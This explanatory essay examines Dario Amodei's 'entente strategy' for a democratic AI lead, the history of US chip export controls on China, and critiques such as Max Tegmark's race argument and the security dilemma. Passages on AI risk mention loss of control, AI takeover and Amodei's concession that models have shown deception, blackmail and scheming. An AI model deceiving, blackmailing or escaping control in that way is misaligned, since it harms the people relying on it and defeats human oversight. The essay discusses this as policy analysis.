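# Dario Amodei's entente strategy and its roots in his earlier views on China

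## Who is Dario Amodei, and what are the chip controls he argues about?

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. The United States had begun withholding both from China two years earlier and has changed its rules almost every year since, so understanding what Amodei was asking for at any given date requires knowing which rules were then in force.

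Amodei was born in San Francisco in 1983. He studied physics at Stanford and earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. After postdoctoral work on cancer cells, he moved into machine learning in November 2014 at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese search company. He left in October 2015 for Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and joined OpenAI in 2016. There he led a safety team and a team that studied scaling laws (the regular way models improve as developers add data and computing power). He also worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and became vice president of research. He and his sister Daniela left in 2020 after a dispute with the company's leadership. In January 2021 they and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, which he has run ever since.

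Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, and it depends on a supply of advanced chips that Chinese buyers also want access to. Amodei's company therefore stands to gain if the government accepts his arguments, though that doesn't make them wrong.

### Chips and the machines that make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that together determine its answers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. To train it, a developer runs text and other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so developers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations it takes.

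In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single H100 would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to finish such a training run. Forty thousand of them would need about a month at peak speed, and rather longer in practice, because no large cluster runs at its peak for weeks on end.

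AI chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, which makes them much better suited to this work than ordinary processors. To run at full speed, they need memory that can supply numbers fast enough and fast links to the other chips in the cluster. The industry calls a developer's total computing capacity "compute", and it depends on how many chips the developer has and how fast they are. Training a model takes compute, and so does every answer the finished model gives, so a company with more chips can serve more customers or run more copies of its model.

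Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them, mostly in Taiwan, though American factories have begun to make some. A factory builds up a chip layer by layer, depositing material, etching it away, treating it, inspecting it and cleaning it, at a scale of billionths of a metre. If a process has 1,000 steps and each step leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, only about 37% survive to the end. Reducing these losses takes years of practice on very expensive equipment, and few companies have managed it for the most advanced chips.

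Lithography is the step in which a machine prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and the newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China. A Chinese factory can partly make up for this by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a fault.

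Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed AI chips were around four times as capable as China's best and were made in far greater numbers, likely about 100 times as many. He said China had plenty of electricity and talent and lagged meaningfully only on compute. These figures come from one side of the debate, since Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security, was arguing for tighter controls, and relied partly on testimony from the Commerce officials who run them. The dependence on ASML is harder to dispute because the company has no competitor in EUV.

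### The American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports by keeping a list of products that need a licence to be shipped to certain destinations. It also announces whether it will review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it expects to refuse them, or under "case-by-case review", which means it may approve them. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing this policy, without changing the list of products.

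Two other tools extend the controls. The Entity List names companies that face tighter licensing. Foreign direct product rules apply American law to goods made abroad with American technology, so the US government can regulate the sale of a chip made in Taiwan.

The first Trump administration used these powers fairly narrowly. It pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from China and restricted sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The Biden administration went much further on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced controls on China as a whole, covering the chips and the equipment China would need to make its own. The controls also restricted expertise, since Americans now needed a licence to help certain advanced Chinese chip plants.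 Officials justified the controls by citing China's weapons programmes, its military planning and its surveillance of its own citizens.

The 2022 rule identified restricted chips partly by the speed of their links to other chips, so a chip that calculated quickly could stay legal if its links were slow enough. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped link speed as a test. The bureau kept its threshold for total performance and added one for performance density, meant to block future workarounds. It also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they took delivery.

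In December 2024 the government extended the controls to many more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) listed two primary objectives, one of which was to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change the future of warfare. That is closer to Amodei's argument than the 2022 justification was. The new controls came less than two months after his essay, but a package that size was surely in preparation well before then, so the timing is not evidence that he influenced it.

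The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with countries other than China. Close allies could buy chips freely. Most other countries got a quota, and export requests were likely to be approved below it and refused above it. China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, but exempted open-weight models, which anyone may download. This rule looks more like Amodei's coalition than any other American measure does, because it offered countries access to chips and models in return for accepting security conditions.

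On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The older controls on China stayed in force. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported that the bureau confirmed in May 2026 guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still needed licences.

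The larger reversal concerned the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged senators to resist exports of H200-class chips to China. Six days later President Trump announced that he would allow such sales to approved customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the decision into effect on 13 January by moving the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.

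According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the permission had several conditions, including that a company's shipments to China not exceed half of what it shipped to American customers for domestic use, that an independent laboratory test the chips in the United States, and that the government collect a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Exporters who wanted to send the same chips to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

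In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and closely related chips to China for the quarter ending 25 October. By then the bigger obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but didn't explain why.

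The US had tightened its own rules a day earlier. Until then, Chinese companies that could not legally buy top Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in foreign data centres, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs licensed chips if it gives such companies access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) put the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. A cluster of that size, running continuously at its peak, would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. Small customers can therefore keep renting, but nobody could train a frontier model under the limit in a useful amount of time.

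| Date | What the US government did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Required licences to send China advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers, and equipment for plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below or advanced memory | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | Added the performance-density test, covered Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, and controlled more types of chipmaking equipment | Bureau of Industry and Security |
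| 2 December 2024 | Controlled high-bandwidth memory, 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and 3 types of software; added 140 names to the Entity List | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 January 2025 | Announced the diffusion rule: chip quotas for most countries, exemptions for close allies, and licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 May 2025 | Stopped enforcement of the diffusion rule and promised to rescind it | Bureau of Industry and Security |
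| 13 January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case approval of H200, AMD MI325X and similar chips for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 16 November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies; formally rescinded the diffusion rule | The Vanguard USA |

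At the end of November 2026, American policy still allowed licensed sales of the H200, but Nvidia was shipping none. The rental rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Vanguard USA reported in *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China's Ministry of Commerce had promised countermeasures without naming any.

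Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, nine months after the first countrywide chip controls, and urged senators to secure the AI supply chain. He was backing an existing policy that had support in both parties. By the time of his October 2024 essay, the government had tightened the controls once and was about to do so again. His support for them is therefore weak evidence of what he thought at either date, since he could have supported them out of long conviction, out of alarm at recent Chinese progress, or because they had become the consensus in Washington. To judge whether he changed his mind in 2024 or said publicly what he already thought, we have to look at the reasons he gave and at what he said about China before the controls existed.

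## What does the entente strategy say, and what are the main objections to it?

Amodei gives his reasons for the entente strategy in a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about medicine, the brain and poverty. The essay describes what could go right in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In the fourth section, "Peace and governance", he supposes that disease and poverty have largely receded and observes that people would still be a threat to one another.

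Amodei defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on a task by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay on the risks of AI, and said again that such a model might be as little as a year or two away, or considerably further off.

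### The argument and its eight claims

Amodei has little faith that technology will spread democracy by itself. People at the start of the twentieth century thought they had put war behind them, but two world wars followed. Thirty years ago the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote of "the End of History", a final triumph of liberal democracy that has not happened. American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China, and it didn't. The internet seemed to favour dissidents around the time of the Arab Spring, but it may have helped autocrats more.

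Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy. He thinks AI will tend to improve health almost whoever uses it, because medicine has no opponent that can also use AI, whereas in human conflict AI can help both sides. If anything, he worries that it will help autocrats, since it should make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. People who want democracy to win will therefore have to fight for it, and he warns that its triumph is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

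He then separates relations between countries from politics inside them. His answer for relations between countries is the entente strategy, which consists of eight claims.

1. Powerful AI will shift power between nations. Amodei assumes this more than he argues it in 2024: he wants democracies to avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians", which presupposes that AI could let one side overpower the other. Amodei filled the gap in 2026 by asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world and taking ten mental steps for every one that anybody else takes.
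2. Democracies must be ahead when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world. He gives two purposes for this, defending the democracies and preventing human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The second goes well beyond self-defence.
3. The chip supply chain is the lever. The coalition secures its own supply and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
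4. The coalition should scale quickly, which means training larger models on more compute without waiting. Denying chips holds the rival back, and scaling moves the coalition forward.
5. The actor is a coalition of democracies and not a single state. Amodei names no members and doesn't say who would take decisions. Geography supplies part of the answer: the United States could not run a chip blockade without the Netherlands and Taiwan.
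6. Military superiority is the stick. The coalition uses AI to become "robustly" stronger than its adversaries.
7. Shared benefits are the carrot. A wider and wider group of countries receives the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that would use it peacefully.
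8. Isolated rivals finally accept the coalition's terms. Once most of the world has joined, the remaining adversaries do better by giving up the competition, taking the benefits and avoiding a fight with a stronger enemy. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

Amodei is firmly committed to preventing AI-powered authoritarianism, which "seems too terrible to contemplate", but he calls the entente strategy only "my current guess" at how to do it. The democracies' lead might be temporary, though they "may be able to parlay" it into something durable, and "optimistically" an eternal 1991 might follow. He expects the strategy to be very difficult and to require close cooperation between AI companies and governments, along with "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to use the carrot and when to use the stick. If he later recommended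 a different method, that alone would not show that he had given up the goal.

Amodei names no Chinese laboratory or model in the section. He mentions China once, as the country that trade failed to liberalise, and otherwise writes of "adversaries", "autocracies" and "a resurgent authoritarian bloc". He gives no estimate of how far ahead the democracies are or need to be. As written, his argument therefore does not depend on any particular Chinese advance, or on whether the leading Chinese developer is six months or five years behind.

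Amodei also discusses politics inside countries, which matters for how a rival would read the rest of the strategy. He thinks that if democracies control the best AI, AI may come to favour democracy everywhere. Democracies could counter foreign propaganda and provide information and AI services through channels that autocracies lack the technical means to block. He mentions Srđa Popović, an activist who helped to topple the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to break a dictator's spell, and suggests that everyone could carry an AI with Popović's skills at a far higher level.

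Others have since argued for a coalition without promising that history will end. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Their position depends on the first five claims, or something close to them, but someone could accept all five and still think the last three are fantasy.

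### The missing RAND paper

In a footnote, Amodei credits the name "entente strategy" to the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research organisation, that "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". If the paper were available, it would show which parts of the argument he took from others and whether it works out the steps that he passes over in a sentence.

Searches found no RAND paper with that title. It may have been published under another title, kept private or never finished. Without the paper, there is no way to tell who wrote it or what its argument was beyond Amodei's one-line description.

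The closest match from the same months is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which the Hoover Institution published in December 2024, less than two months after Amodei's essay. In it, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work very hard with its allies "to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Jason Matheny, whom Hoover identified as RAND's president, was one of the four authors.

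The resemblance is limited. The report is mainly about preparing for attacks by people who use AI as a weapon. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, it proposes three circles of international cooperation: among the core participants in coalition defence, among countries that produce AI, and among the wider community worried about the risks. The summary has no obvious counterpart to the bargain in which isolated rivals give up competing. Only Matheny's job and the timing connect the report to Amodei's footnote, so it would be a mistake to treat one as the other.

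RAND publishes people who disagree with one another, so a RAND paper on the entente would not make it RAND's policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States keep its options open and concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, however the technology develops. Frelinger and Mueller expressly distinguish this course from winning the race to advanced AI and from slowing it down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the more common name for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, though Amodei dislikes the term.)

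### Racing towards something nobody can control

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), by Max Tegmark, is the best-known attack on the strategy. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, quotes Amodei's proposal at length and calls it a delusion. He focuses on the words "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build AGI.

He argues that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety to win. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he thinks both sides will lose this one as soon as either finishes, because the winner will have built something it cannot control. He calls this a suicide race and argues that the outcome will be the same even if the first uncontrollable system belongs to a democracy.

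Tegmark's objection depends on the premise that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He notes that forecasts of AGI have moved much closer, while the control problem has turned out harder than many researchers expected. He says much of what companies call alignment trains a model not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code tools and other software. He considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive, and challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for doing it.

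Tegmark's objection concerns an issue that Amodei had set aside. Amodei later described the 2024 essay as a picture of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed". That assumption is fair when writing about cures for disease, since the cures come after the dangerous period. It works less well for the entente, because the coalition has to deny chips and scale quickly before powerful AI exists, when the risks have not been addressed. Section 4 has nothing on how a coalition in a hurry would keep its own systems under control.

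Amodei addresses Tegmark's premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he denies that AI systems will inevitably seek power, or that anyone can show from first principles that they probably will. In his view, the pessimists picture a machine that pursues one goal with perfect consistency. But Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these characters. He still calls loss of control a real risk "with a measurable probability", and believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

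This is a reasonable answer to the claim that disaster is certain, but it only partly answers Tegmark. Amodei concedes that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and that training them is "more an art than a science". If so, it matters a great deal whether a race makes disaster more likely, and rejecting inevitability doesn't settle that. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)* argues that AI technologists already use the supposed arms race as a pretext for discarding safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age, and cites a 2025 article co-written by Amodei among its examples of the arms-race claim. This may or may not be fair to his motives.

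In the forum discussion under Tegmark's essay, one commenter argued that racing could still make sense for the United States if loss of control is possible but not certain. That would depend on how likely an AI takeover is, how bad it would be for China to get controllable AI first, and how likely China is to race whatever the United States does. Made-up numbers can illustrate how these three factors interact.

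Suppose an American government scores losing control of AI at 0, China getting controllable AI first at 0.3, both countries holding back at 0.9, and the democracies getting it first at 1. Suppose also that the United States wins if it races, and that the chance of losing control is the same whoever builds the system. If that chance is 30%, racing has an expected score of 0.7. Holding back scores 0.9 if China also holds back, but its expected score is only 0.21 (70% of 0.3) if China goes ahead. Racing is therefore the better choice if the chance that China would race anyway is above 29%.

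| Chance that whoever builds it loses control | Value of racing | How likely China must be to race anyway before racing is the better bet |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 83% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Different scores would change the thresholds, and all of them would rise if racing itself raised the danger. But a government could rationally race even with an 80% chance of catastrophe if it was nearly sure that its rival would go ahead regardless. Tegmark's label of "suicide race" doesn't refute this unpleasant result. His objection holds only if losing control is nearly certain or if China would stop.

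Tegmark argues that China would stop because the Chinese Communist Party, like the American government, doesn't want to lose power to a machine. Each government would therefore ban uncontrollable AI at home out of self-interest, even without a treaty, and the two could then press the rest of the world to do the same. On this view, the probabilities in the table are linked, because China becomes less likely to race as the danger becomes more obvious. An American government that believed catastrophe was 80% likely should therefore focus on convincing Beijing of that too.

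The weak point in Tegmark's argument is that leaders might see the danger and gamble anyway, because they fear the other side's victory more. Another commenter made this objection and added that a country could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly continuing a military programme. To rule that out, each side would need a way to inspect the other's laboratories, so self-interest alone would not be enough. Tegmark replied that leaders haven't yet understood the payoffs. That may be true, but it is a hope about China much like the ones he criticises in Amodei.

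Tegmark's alternative has problems too. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", which he defines as AI that we can control and that helps with specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines must. Several commenters objected that everybody favours AI that we can control, and that the dispute is over which systems meet that definition. One doubted that anyone could enforce the limits for long. Even if large training runs stopped, better algorithms and cheaper hardware might bring dangerous systems within reach of small data centres and eventually home computers, which governments would also have to police.

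A better defence of the entente against Tegmark, which Amodei doesn't use in section 4, is that a country well ahead can slow down and test its systems without being overtaken, while one in a close race cannot. One forum commenter listed as an open question whether the leader needs "room to manoeuvre" to develop AGI safely. If it does, a clear lead reduces the danger that Tegmark describes. But the coalition would have to use up its lead to gain this safety. With a twelve-month advantage, it could pause for up to twelve months, and it wouldn't be scaling quickly during that time. In 2024 Amodei asks for speed and doesn't say when the coalition should stop.

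### How the strategy looks to a rival

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's efforts to protect itself make another country less safe. The second country arms in response, the first takes this as proof of hostile intent, and both end up poorer and in more danger, even if neither meant to attack. This is hard to avoid because most weapons can be used for both defence and attack, and no government can be sure of another's intentions.

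A Chinese official would read section 4 as saying that a coalition of democracies intended to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, use AI to achieve robust military superiority, and isolate its adversaries until they gave up. The section also describes uncensorable information services and an AI version of the activist Srđa Popović in everyone's pocket. These would look to the Chinese government like a plan for its overthrow, although Amodei presents them as a level playing field and says that democracies probably wouldn't need to spread propaganda of their own.

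In a textbook security dilemma, each side misreads the other, so reassurance can help. This official would have misread very little, because Amodei openly hopes that authoritarian governments will give way to democratic ones. Even if the coalition promised never to invade, the ruling party would still have good reason to fear its success.

The danger is probably greatest before anyone has powerful AI. A government that expects to be hopelessly outmatched in five years has a reason to act while it can still do damage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction" in a 2025 paper. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a situation in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would meet preventive sabotage from its rivals. Those rivals would have targets, because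 nobody can hide or move the data centres that train frontier models.

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also co-wrote a call for "democratic advantage" with three others in December 2024. The two views can be consistent, since an advantage isn't the same as dominance. But then there must be some size of lead at which rivals switch from competing to sabotage. The entente's lead has to stay below that size while still being large enough to make rivals give up competing. Amodei doesn't discuss how large a lead would provoke sabotage, or whether any lead could meet both conditions.

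The name is unlucky here. "Entente" is French for an understanding, and in English it usually refers to the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. German leaders saw that alignment as encirclement, and historians still argue over how far the fear of it drove Germany to war in 1914. (Tsarist Russia was also no democracy, so the original entente was hardly a coalition for promoting one.)

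The best reply is that the rivalry already exists and holding back wouldn't end it. The game that best fits this reply is the prisoner's dilemma, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon name in the title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. If the AI race has that structure, a country that restrains itself merely loses. A commenter on Tegmark's essay made the same point by asking whether there was any reason to think China would hold off if the West did.

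That reply justifies competing, but Amodei proposes more than that. A country could keep its laboratories ahead and its defences strong without announcing a plan to isolate its rivals until they gave in. Rivals could also escape the prisoner's dilemma through an agreement that each side can check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* considers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies as one of four possible institutions. Two of the others are named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Amodei mentions neither inspection nor arms control in his account of the entente, though nothing in the strategy rules them out.

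The carrot is the closest Amodei comes to reassuring rivals, since a rival promised a share of the benefits has less to fear from losing the race if it believes the promise. A coalition might also frighten its adversaries less than a single state would, because several governments would have to agree before it attacked anyone. Amodei makes neither point explicitly. His remark about "extraordinarily wise decisions" suggests that he knows the stick could backfire, but in section 4 he does not explain how to deal with a rival that strikes early. Experts remain divided on how much the race contributes to the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the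 race.

### Can a temporary lead last?

If chip denial works, the coalition keeps control of its systems, and nobody sabotages anything, the democracies would have the clear advantage that Amodei wanted, "even just a temporary one". But he offers only one hedged sentence, about turning superiority into a durable advantage, on how they would get from there to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

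One objection is that the democracies have had the upper hand before, and by Amodei's own account it did not end the authoritarian threat. In 1991 the United States had no military equal, and the democracies could also offer trade and membership of Western institutions as incentives. Thirty-odd years later, Amodei sees a resurgent authoritarian bloc and the approach of a second Cold War. He would presumably reply that powerful AI changes what an advantage can achieve. But he has also said that AI has no built-in tendency to favour democracy, and he expects such a tendency to appear only in a world that the democracies already lead.

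One way the lead could last is if AI progress speeds up, because the same lead in time then becomes a larger lead in capability. If the capability of the best models, on some measure, doubles every six months and the rival is a year behind, the leader is four times ahead. If AI systems begin to design their own successors and the doubling time falls to three months, the same one-year gap puts the leader sixteen times ahead. If progress flattens out, the capability gap closes even if the rival gets no faster.

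In 2024 Amodei wrote in a footnote that powerful AI would probably help to build more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. On that view, the leader would not keep pulling further ahead of its rivals. By 2026 he was describing this feedback loop as "gathering steam month by month" and perhaps only a year or two from the point where one generation of AI builds the next without help. If the later view is right, a durable lead is more plausible, but the race also looks more frightening to anyone who is behind, and the people in charge of the leading systems have less time to check them.

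Whether rivals can catch up is disputed. *Kritik Bakış's Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (2026)* describes one camp that expects rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly and another that expects catching up to become slower and costlier, giving the first mover a lasting advantage. The entente strategy works only if the second camp is right or if rivals sign an agreement before they catch up. A rival could also erase the lead at once by stealing a model's weights.

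The other way is to make the advantage permanent by agreement while it exists, which is what Amodei has in mind. In his plan, rivals "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits. He doesn't say what giving up would involve. If it means closing data centres, somebody has to inspect them. If it means only a promise, a rival can take the benefits, study the technology and compete again later.

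Trust is a bigger problem for the rival than for the coalition. Once the rival has given up its own powerful AI, it cannot make the coalition keep its side of the bargain. Governments in this position tend to think of Libya, which agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. A coalition that says openly it wants to promote democracy would struggle to convince an autocrat that the offer was safe.

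The Atoms for Peace comparison doesn't help much with this. Eisenhower's offer appealed to countries that had no nuclear technology, and many of them accepted inspections in return for the technology. It didn't persuade the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb four years earlier, to stop competing. The bargain didn't always hold elsewhere, either. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI might be a better incentive in one respect, because the coalition could run the models in its own data centres and withdraw access from anyone who broke the terms, whereas a reactor stays in the country that received it.

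The strongest argument for the bargain is the size of the benefits it offers. In the section on poverty, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. At that rate, an economy would reach about six times its original size in a decade. Few governments of poor countries would turn that down to stay neutral between the United States and China, and China might well reconsider if it saw its partners leave.

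But Amodei expects half of that growth to come from technology spreading naturally, much as mobile phones reached sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets. The coalition can't offer as a reward what countries will get anyway. He also writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else, yet in the next section he makes a share of the benefits depend on supporting the coalition's strategy. These positions could be compatible if the conditions were mild and the benefits were luxuries. If the benefits include cures for disease, the coalition must either give them away and lose its bargaining power, or withhold them from sick people because of their governments' alignment. He doesn't say which benefits would be conditional.

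The American government has since tried a limited version of the trade in the diffusion rule. The next administration dropped the rule after four months, saying it offended countries in the second tier. This suggests that countries notice when an offer of partnership ranks them, and that a coalition led by an elected government may not keep the same offer open long enough to matter. The reversal was partly due to the change of president, though, so it doesn't prove that such a bargain must fail.

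If persuasion fails, the coalition's remaining option is to use its military superiority to stop a rival's AI programme by force, or threaten to. Amodei never proposes this, and his language about a rival that prefers to "not fight a superior foe" leaves open whether the coalition would ever start the fight. A threat is unlikely to end a competition between great powers unless the coalition is willing to carry it out, which would mean risking war with a nuclear-armed country. Section 4 offers no alternative to persuasion and coercion if the lead is running out and the rivals have still not signed an agreement.

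## How is denying chips supposed to produce a lead, and does the reasoning hold?

The bargain with rivals, the threat behind it and any pause for safety work all depend on having a lead, and Amodei expects much of that lead to come from keeping chips away from China. He largely assumed this in *Machines of Loving Grace* and explained it in three later pieces.

*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, urged the incoming administration to tighten the chip controls. Matt Pottinger had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones for what looked like far less money. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek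 and Export Controls*, his fullest account of how denying chips is supposed to produce a lead.

The third piece is a letter from July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release led Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and it published a reply in which Amodei said he had never wanted a ban and cared much more about chips.

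### Why cheaper training doesn't mean fewer chips

Amodei starts from the scaling laws. To illustrate them, he supposes that a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. If one discovery doubles efficiency, a company can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million.

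Amodei argues that the company will buy more chips when training becomes more efficient, because a smarter model is worth so much. A company with $100 million to spend will still spend it all, training the model that would previously have cost $200 million. On his made-up figures, that model would solve about 66% of the tasks. Total spending keeps rising because each improvement makes the next, smarter model affordable. Victorian Britain similarly burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

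He used this to argue that DeepSeek's costs were normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. Together, these estimates put V3's expected cost at about an eighth of Sonnet's, and DeepSeek's reported $6 million was no lower than that. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction. Outsiders can't fully check this argument, since he gave no exact cost for Sonnet and the factor of two was his own judgement.

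DeepSeek made R1 by adding a second stage of training, in which the model practises reasoning through problems and successful attempts are reinforced. The method was so new that every company was spending very little on it, and going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Several companies could therefore make a good reasoning model if they started from a strong base model. Amodei expected this to change as companies raised their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

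He was probably right about that window, but another could open whenever somebody invents a new kind of training. A rival with few chips can keep up while the new method needs little compute, and falls behind only once it needs a lot. Denying chips is therefore least effective just after a breakthrough.

### One power or two

In January 2025 Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, so the open question was whether China would too.

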